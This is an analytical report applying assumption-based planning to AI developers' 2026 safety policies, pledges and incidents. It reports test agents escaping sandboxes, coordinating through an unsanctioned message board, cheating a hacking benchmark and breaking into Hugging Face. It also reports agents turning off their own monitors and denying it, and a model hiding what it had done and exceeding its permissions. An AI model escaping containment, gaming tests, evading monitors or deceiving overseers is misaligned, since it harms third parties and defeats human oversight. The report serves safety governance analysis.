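A year is too short for the obvious shaping action, lobbying for regulation. If it takes three years to persuade a legislature and pass a law (a guess, and perhaps an optimistic one), and the assumption might fail in early 2026, lobbying needed to begin by early 2023, before the policy existed. By the warning-time test, it could not wait for any signpost.

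### Shaping actions and a missing hedge

Anthropic did start early. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, and the company has advocated regulation since. It also tried to lead by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

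These actions worked up to a point. By Anthropic's account, its policy helped to inform early AI law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's codes of practice have begun to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. None of these measures requires a rival to stop. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison fits a shaping action that takes longer to work than the warning allows.

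The pledge had hedges against some failures. Anthropic promised to plan its finances for the income it would lose during a pause, and customers would have kept the models they already had. The emergency clause covered a rogue state. But Anthropic had no hedge against the ordinary failure, in which commercial rivals carried on and governments did little. It could amend the policy with its board's approval, and eventually did, but that power did not prepare it for this failure.

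Anthropic could have hedged by writing the competitor conditions into its policy in 2023 instead of 2026. It could have said then what it would do if it had to choose between pausing alone and continuing, and which parts of its promise it would still keep. Critics would have found the 2023 policy less impressive, but they would have had less reason to call it misleading, and employees who joined because of the pledge would have known its conditions.

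### The record since February 2026

Single political events are hard to interpret, so it helps to keep a record like RAND's. The pledge depended on the assumption that rivals and governments would come to accept limits too. That is the assumption to track, so corroborating instances are signs that it is failing.

The most prominent counterexample came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to twelve months more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a level that Anthropic's 2023 policy called a catastrophe. He proposed that companies give independent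 evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Outlook India judges that neither man fully endorsed the plan. OpenAI accepted only inspection, which would constrain it much less than a limit on speed.

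The governments that mattered most were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Yet within weeks the United States and China had taken steps towards a channel for reporting AI incidents, and on 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, so companies can back out. But Amodei says it calls for measures similar to his embedded evaluators, which is more than the administration had seemed willing to support earlier that month.

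Companies also began to pause work voluntarily. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted some outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI interrupted training after incidents of its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained AI for research on future models. Mathur adds that more than 100 further employees were moving to safety projects, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei said he might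 extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic still paused voluntarily after February, in a close race where it had not promised to do so. Its policy permitted the pause. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in the July version of the policy it stated that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises did not cover.

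Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Acting alone, however, Anthropic paused for six weeks, less than the few months that separate it from its rivals. That is about what one would expect from a developer that will stop only while it can avoid being overtaken. To get the rest of that year or two, Amodei needs the cooperation of the rivals and governments that the 2023 policy had counted on, and he has now proposed a law that would let regulators block both the training and the release of dangerous models.

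The November delay also provides the first real test of whether Anthropic could afford to stop. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, so investors could react at once. Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. One day's trading can't show why they rose, and investors might respond differently to a delay of a year, or to one in which a competitor took the lead. The rise is still some evidence against the view that any pause will lower the share price.

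### Did the retreat make a race more likely?

A company that plans for a race may help cause one, much as a visible hedge can undermine a shaping action. RAND advises keeping such hedges secret, but Anthropic could hardly have withdrawn a public promise in secret.

Whether the retreat mattered depends on what rivals want. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause, and score the results as follows. (The numbers are an illustration.)

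| Result for a company | Score |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 |
| It continues while the other pauses | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 |
| It pauses while the other continues | 0 |

If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A believable pledge could raise a rival's estimate of *p* above that threshold. Withdrawing the pledge could lower the estimate below it again, which would make the assumption of a race partly self-fulfilling.

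Now suppose that continuing while the other pauses is worth 5, because the company values winning more than a shared pause. Continuing is then better than pausing at every value of *p*. The pledge would never have restrained such a rival, so dropping it would do no harm.

The evidence doesn't settle which of these is more accurate. Altman's quick offer to match Anthropic's evaluators suggests that at least one rival will reciprocate when it has to give up little. Musk's remark that research is unlikely to slow suggests that he either wants to win or expects nobody to pause. The effect also depends on how many people believed the pledge. If rivals shared the early critic's doubts, their estimate of *p* was already low and the events of February changed little.

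Zvi Mowshowitz worries more about what Anthropic builds than about what it promises. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that by racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to lead on safety, Anthropic pushes others both to race and to work on safety, which is a bad bargain if its safety standards are still inadequate, as he believes. If he is right, the company was helping to make the assumption of a race true even while its pledge was in force. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field, but he answers that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

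Anthropic could still try to make the assumption false with a narrower promise. It now offers to match its competitors' safety only if all of them can show that their risks are contained, so one developer that can't show this voids the offer. It could instead promise to pause for as long as one named rival does. Each company would need a way to check that the other was still pausing, which embedded evaluators could provide. The companies might also need the government's permission, since Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without official support.

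## OpenAI's 2026 test incidents and the assumption of containment

Anthropic's pledge depended on rivals and governments it could not control, while OpenAI's safety policy depended on its own models staying in their test environments until the company chose to release them. The models got out of those environments in July 2026. The classification of OpenAI's assumptions and signposts below is original analysis.

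### Safeguards that began at release

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which are High and Critical. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi liked that the first version had separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further. The version in force in 2026 kept that distinction. A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. The blog post *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026) discusses this rule.

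OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, has a similar boundary. It covers models deployed externally, and extends to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

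This arrangement makes sense if a model can do little harm before its release. It also suits the way OpenAI tests for hacking ability. A test with the usual safety filters on would partly measure the filters, so the company turns them off. It then depends much more on the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model runs, to keep the model away from the internet and from OpenAI's own systems.

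Neither policy's boundary makes sense unless models stay contained during training and testing, but RAND would want more evidence before attributing an assumption to a plan's owners. OpenAI later provided that evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July tests lacked the instructions and automatic reviewers that restrain models in its products. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs but not these tests. OpenAI already had an incident-response plan, but according to its technical report, it had to add rules for when staff must escalate a warning, clarity about who can stop a run, and a quick way to halt one kind of test across the company. RAND counts a lack of guidance on failure as a sign of an implicit assumption.

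### About 1,200 agents

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model of comparable scale that it did not intend to release. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and some may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, but many looked for a way to cheat, and some left the sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the tests.

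METR and Redwood Research sent three people to investigate, including Ajeya Cotra, who had written the Magma scenario. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the same name that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 700 agents joined the attack.

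According to Greenblatt, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every problem, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. OpenAI found that this effort gained the agents nothing, because its scorer did not run the check they were trying to pass. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and declined to join.

OpenAI did not notice at the time that its agents were attacking another company. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led staff to investigate. They connected the two events on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, and told the public on 21 July.

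### Warnings between April and July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The table lists the main ones and how long each came before the intrusion began on 11 July.

| Event in 2026 | When OpenAI learned of it | When it told the public | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: an agent writes a file to a shared internal service | Not stated | By 26 August | Unknown |
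| 8 May: an agent without internet access tries to get it and fails | Not stated | By 26 August | Unknown |
| 12–26 May: agents leave one another notes, and some reach the internet against the rules | Late May | By 26 August | About six weeks |
| 26 June: agents in a hacking test take control of the shared service | 27 June, in part | By 26 August | Two weeks |
| 4 July: the agents' activity brings the service down | 5 July | By 26 August | Six days |
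| A long-running model fails in internal use in ways that earlier tests had not covered | By 20 July | 20 July | Unknown |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access to that model, built new tests from its failures and then restored limited access. This shows that the company could respond well to a warning when the right people saw it.

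The April file could easily have been innocent, but the events of late May were much clearer. An agent that reaches the internet from an environment without internet access has broken the assumption of containment, even if it does no damage. On 26 May, agents in separate research made unauthorised changes on Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

Under the warning-time test, a warning's value depends on how long the remedy takes. Stopping a test takes hours; on 19 July, staff began shutting down ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alert. Rebuilding the containment takes weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 18 August, about four weeks after the work began, a significant number of research tasks were still waiting for secure environments. OpenAI could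 perhaps have finished a rebuild in time if it had started in late May. The warnings of 27 June and 5 July came too late for a rebuild, but early enough to stop the tests.

The clearest missed chance was on 27 June. On-call staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service went down a week later, responders rebuilt it and fixed the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in late May and the on-call staff in June.

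RAND advises planners to decide who will watch each signpost. People at OpenAI saw the signposts but had no clear rule about whom to tell or when to stop. The failure resembles that of the military staffs in Rydmark's account, but at OpenAI unclear responsibilities explain at least part of the delay.

Better monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company now knows what such an attack looks like. The alert would also have prevented the break-in only if someone had then stopped the run.

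Other developers relied on the same assumption. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions Google in what it calls a series of reports of AI misbehaviour. RAND advises showing a list of assumptions to an outsider, but an outsider from another AI company might have found nothing missing from OpenAI's list.

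### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym by 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach Critical. OpenAI now treated developing and testing models as a growing risk in itself.

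The new rules extended monitoring to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring is estimated to add 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

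In September a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, staff got a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model carried on for nearly two and a half hours, until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI had largely fixed the problem of warnings not reaching anyone with authority, but it still could not stop a model quickly. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

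OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, for different reasons. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. The release-stage part of its policy worked in this case, since tests found a problem and the company held the model back. But a model that exceeds its permissions is also harder to contain, and withholding it from release does not reduce the risk during training.

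### Writing the assumption into a safety case

On 29 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers write a safety case before they run reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used safety cases, which the paper defines as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. That definition covers only deployment, as OpenAI's main safeguards had. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

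The writers of a safety case start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. They also record what has to be true for the evidence to count. For a hacking test, part of the case might read as follows. (The example is an illustration.)

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't leave the sandbox | Other models tried to break out and failed | Those models attack at least as well as the one in the test |
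| If it does leave, staff will stop it before it harms anyone | Timed drills | Harm takes longer than detection and stopping together |

The second claim can be checked against the timing of the incidents. In September, detecting and stopping the activity took somewhat more than two and a half hours. In July, about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a response as slow as September's would still have prevented the break-in. It would be too slow for a model that could do the same damage in an hour.

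A safety case might not have stopped the July tests from starting. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and managers could reasonably have accepted that as evidence. The case would have been more useful in late May, because an agent on the internet plainly contradicts a written claim that agents can't reach it. Whoever had approved the tests would then have had to withdraw the approval or defend it.

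OpenAI's proposal overlaps with much of RAND's five steps. The table draws on The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and the Chinese site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, but the matching of the proposal to RAND's steps is this report's own.

| RAND's step | Closest part of OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|
| Find load-bearing assumptions | A structured safety argument before training starts |
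| Find which are vulnerable | Attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model in training |
| Define signposts | Live monitoring, and limits on how often a model recognises that it is in a test |
| Take shaping actions | Remove faulty tasks, and avoid rewarding models for cheating |
| Take hedging actions | Pause a run automatically if nobody answers a serious alert, keep records that nobody can alter, and trace every later use of a misaligned model |

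The automatic pause addresses a failure like September's if nobody answers the alert. It would not have helped in September, when a reviewer answered in three minutes and the model kept working.

The two methods differ most in what their users are trying to show. People write a safety case to argue that a run is safe enough, usually because they want to start it, while RAND's hedging step assumes that something has failed. OpenAI tries to correct for the writers' optimism by having several senior managers review each case, each with a veto. It also wants the managers in charge of a run to answer for the case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it may also make them reluctant to admit that a case they approved was wrong.

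Vetoes and evidence will not reveal an assumption that nobody has thought of, so a developer could first use RAND's search for implicit assumptions and put the results into the safety case. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use after training. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

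### Training without the internet

OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, and Clubic reports that OpenAI carries out a simulated attack on its containment before each such run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that in the first simulated attacks, agents escaped their virtual machines, found new ways to reach the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. This time OpenAI was looking for such failures, so it learned of them at once, and it says it fixed the flaws.

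The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

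By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases and had made the old assumption of containment explicit. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it still depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, so containment remains a load-bearing assumption, although it now has a backup.

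Monitoring is most useful as a backup if it fails independently of containment. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If the same skill defeats both, the figure could be close to one in 100. There is some reason to worry about a shared weakness. Clubic reports that in early October two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring during ordinary programming work. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI found that both had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's.

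OpenAI has since made monitoring central to a proposal for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set level of capability. At the first level, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would define the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching a level that requires proof.

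## Plans written for different political conditions

Hobbhahn planned for a world in which nobody is willing to stop racing, and one of his readers objected that he had left out the work of changing that world. Three works from 2025 and 2026 treat political conditions as something that varies or that people can change. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt matches plans to different amounts of political will. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and argues for building the ability to halt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a deal between the United States and China. None of the three applies RAND's method, so this report does its own sorting of their proposals into shaping and hedging.

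### A plan for each amount of political will

Greenblatt labels his plans with letters according to the conditions a developer might face. Plan A assumes the most political will to deal with misalignment and the most lead time, and both decrease from Plan A to Plan D. The AI Futures Project uses "Plan A" more narrowly, for the specific agreement it wants the United States and China to sign.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a companion document to *AI 2040* about what a responsible frontier company should do in a Plan C scenario. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors explained that this roadmap assumes much less lead time than the deal would provide. The roadmap also notes which decisions the company should change if events don't go as expected. Its authors call it a very rough draft.

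A set of plans like Greenblatt's is mainly a hedge, because it tells a developer what to do at different levels of political will. If the will for a treaty never appears, a company with a Plan C roadmap still has something to follow. But the company needs a political signpost to know which plan applies. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown and then, within weeks, signed a voluntary safety accord with the leading developers. People within the same company could reasonably have disagreed about how much political will there was.

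### Building an off switch before anyone wants to use it

The research agenda comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The team expects superintelligence built in the near term to escape human control by default and probably to cause human extinction. It wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to continue safely.

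The team accepts that there is too little political will for a halt now, so it mainly asks governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere if they ever decide to. A government can support this without agreeing that a halt is necessary, because the same powers would help against terrorists who use AI.

The agenda compares this course with three others. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch is close to the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little interference. In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck any rival project that looks dangerous. The team rates the risks of each as follows.

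| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team used its own judgement to rate each scenario as if it had come about. It lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of a halt, but the ratings don't include the chance that a government tries for one and fails, which a planner would also need to know.

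The agenda is most useful when it describes what each scenario requires. Threat of Sabotage, for example, works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. It also works better while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, because such a project is hard to hide. A change in training methods could therefore end a stable political arrangement even if governments still wanted the same things.

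People who plan for a race assume that governments won't act. In RAND's terms, the Off Switch is a hedge against that assumption failing, even though the failure would be welcome. If a disaster suddenly changed governments' minds, they would want to stop dangerous training but would have no way to find all of it or to check that their rivals had stopped too. The team expects an Off Switch to take months or more to build, and political opinion can change in weeks, so by the warning-time test governments should consider starting to build one now.

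The agenda also divides a halt into three stages. Governments would first deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control, then pause development for months or years, and then set up a longer moratorium. The team thinks an emergency might create the political will for the pause and the moratorium, if humanity survives it.

The agenda covers shaping in less detail. It is a catalogue of about 400 research questions, including how to build a common understanding of the risks and win support for the Off Switch, and it mostly leaves the answers to others. It also leaves open what should happen after a halt.

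One objection is that a government could use such a switch to entrench itself. The team concedes some risk of this but argues that a treaty with equal obligations for all sides is less dangerous than a halt imposed by whichever country wins the race. The proposal also lacks good precedents. Governments banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the team notes that such technologies usually had modest short-term benefits. AI will probably be extremely useful long before anyone has to stop, and the computers that could train a dangerous model also do a lot of harmless work.

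Others have also supported preparing early. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

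According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They present *AI 2040* as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, not a prediction. In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

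The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not listed as a co-author, gives a guide to the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The deal works roughly like this:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres big enough to hold them. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
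3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train better AI under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these AIs in closely guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, if they are very certain that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over a few matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons.

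Verification would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to get ready.

From RAND's point of view, the plan is unusual because it expects its main political assumption to fail eventually. Alexander points out that Russia and the United States kept their nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5 per cent of chips also limits how long the deal can work, because the project calculates that a secret programme could use them to gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will also make dangerous AI easier to train in secret.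 The plan therefore aims to finish the alignment work before the deal is likely to break, using the same subtraction that RAND uses to find a latest safe starting date.

The plan assumes that the United States acts sensibly. Alexander explains that the United States makes only good decisions in the story because the authors stipulate this, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and cheats when that is to its advantage. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the plan does not state the political assumptions behind this. It seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can settle only with China. The reader doubts this, and also asks why the government would not take over the AI companies, since it has legal powers that might allow it and has taken drastic measures before, such as banning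 alcohol. The reader would have been satisfied with a list of the assumptions, which is the first step in RAND's method.

The plan includes both shaping and hedging. Publishing an attractive goal is shaping, since it may make voters and officials more willing to pursue a deal. Alexander also gives a hedging argument, borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman, that real political change happens in crises and the people who already have a plausible plan get their way. By that argument, today's lack of political will doesn't matter much.

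### Is it only a wish?

A reader of Astral Codex Ten called the plan a fantasy and a "wish-list". The reader argued that only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, and that a deal on AI would likewise need a right-wing president with firm support from his own side and some trust from the other. The reader added that the country would have to find one within three or four years.

This description is fair, and Alexander himself calls the plan a wish list. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi replies that unlikely things do happen, and that a scenario without any would be even less likely. That is true, but it doesn't make this particular event more probable. A better defence is that some of the preparation is cheap and useful even if the deal never happens. This applies much better to the verification research than to the later parts of the plan, which are useless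 without a treaty.

Dave Friedman objects more specifically, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that inspectors can tell each country whether the other is keeping the deal but can't settle who should be ahead. The plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Alexander's account partly confirms this, since he expects China to sign because it is losing and would gain from an enforced tie. In the story, the United States agrees because it has decided that it can't control events while the race continues. The authors stipulate that Washington reaches this conclusion, although persuading it to do so is the hardest political step.

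Others doubt that China would keep its word. The AI Futures Project gives a secret Chinese programme less than a 10 per cent chance of winning and concludes that China wouldn't try. A reader of its blog answered that China could sign, cheat, and still gain from slowing America down even if the secret programme failed. The country that is behind does gain from any slowdown, but it would lose that gain if the cheating were discovered and the deal ended. The reader has therefore shown that cheating is tempting, but not that China would be better off doing it.

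The deal also needs a way to make decisions, because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how high to set the ceiling, and each would have commercial and military reasons to want a different level. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it describes inspection and mutual threats in detail but includes no real decision procedures.

The most worrying objection is that the deal might work for several years and then collapse. By then, both countries would have built more data centres while holding back research on algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this stock of computing power could lead to a much faster intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) than would otherwise have happened. How much this matters depends on how dangerous it would have been to have no deal. If extinction was 99 per cent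 likely anyway, a faster explosion can't make things much worse. If the risk was only 10 per cent and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the broken deal could be far more dangerous than no deal.

The authors knew about this problem, and their answer is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, under which each country can disable the other's data centres. In Forethought's example, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. The arrangement is both a shaping action, because it discourages either side from leaving the deal, and a hedge, because it limits the damage if one does. A member of the team writes in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that the deal breaking down seems a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

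Some supporters would avoid the problem by restricting chips instead. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the plan for months proposed "Plan A*", in which governments limit the supply of computing power to slow research on algorithms without stopping it. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. *AI 2040* also sketches a "Plan S" for a much longer stop, which one of its authors said might even be better than the main plan.

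### When training methods and politics change together

Dewar and colleagues tell planners to imagine one failure at a time unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. Most of the AI plans described so far depend on the training method and the political environment staying the same. Two assumptions can fail in only three combinations, so a planner can study all of them.

Suppose politics and training methods each have a 0.4 probability of changing before the planning horizon. The table compares the case where the changes are independent with one where politics has a 0.7 probability of changing if training methods change.

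| Outcome | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay the same | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Only training methods change | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Only politics changes | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Both change | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

It may seem odd that correlation makes both the best and the worst outcome more likely. The reason is that each change still has a total probability of 0.4. If the two happen together more often, each happens alone less often, and more futures are left in which neither happens. In general:

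P(both stay the same) = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + P(both change) = 0.2 + P(both change)

So every increase in the probability of a joint failure adds the same amount to the probability that nothing fails.

Whether correlation helps depends on how the organisation has prepared. A company with no hedges succeeds only if both assumptions hold, so correlation raises its chance of success from 36 to 48 per cent. A company that has followed RAND's usual advice and has a working hedge for each failure alone, but none for both at once, fails only if both assumptions fail. Correlation lowers its chance of success from 84 to 72 per cent.

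The two changes can be correlated even if neither causes the other. As Karnofsky argued, both have less time to happen if transformative AI comes soon. Suppose it is equally likely to come early or late, and that each assumption independently has a 0.1 probability of failing if it comes early and 0.7 if it comes late. Each then fails with probability 0.4 overall, as before. But both fail with probability 0.25, the average of 0.01 and 0.49, instead of the 0.16 expected if the failures were uncorrelated overall. Uncertainty about timelines is enough to produce most of the correlation in the table.

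Training methods can also affect politics directly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trained in the newer way, and their attack was one of Amodei's reasons for calling for a slowdown. But politics can also affect training, with the opposite effect. Alexander expects developers under the deal to keep their models' reasoning readable, because they would no longer have to race. If the race continues, they have more reason to adopt efficient designs that write out less of their reasoning. Hobbhahn's preferred plan needs the race to continue and the reasoning to stay readable, so for him a change in politics would make a harmful change in training less likely. If that effect were strong enough to reduce the probability that both changes happen to 0.08, the probability that both of his assumptions hold would be only 0.28.

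The historical record doesn't show which effect is stronger. Developers moved to automatically checked tasks in late 2024 and early 2025, while American politics was turning against regulation. The calls for a slowdown came more than a year later. A planner with a one-year horizon would have seen the move to these tasks but not the calls for a slowdown, while one with a three-year horizon would have seen both. There is also only one history, and elections and wars change politics for reasons unrelated to model training. The effect of timelines is the best reason to expect some positive correlation, but the figure of 0.7 is still only an illustration.

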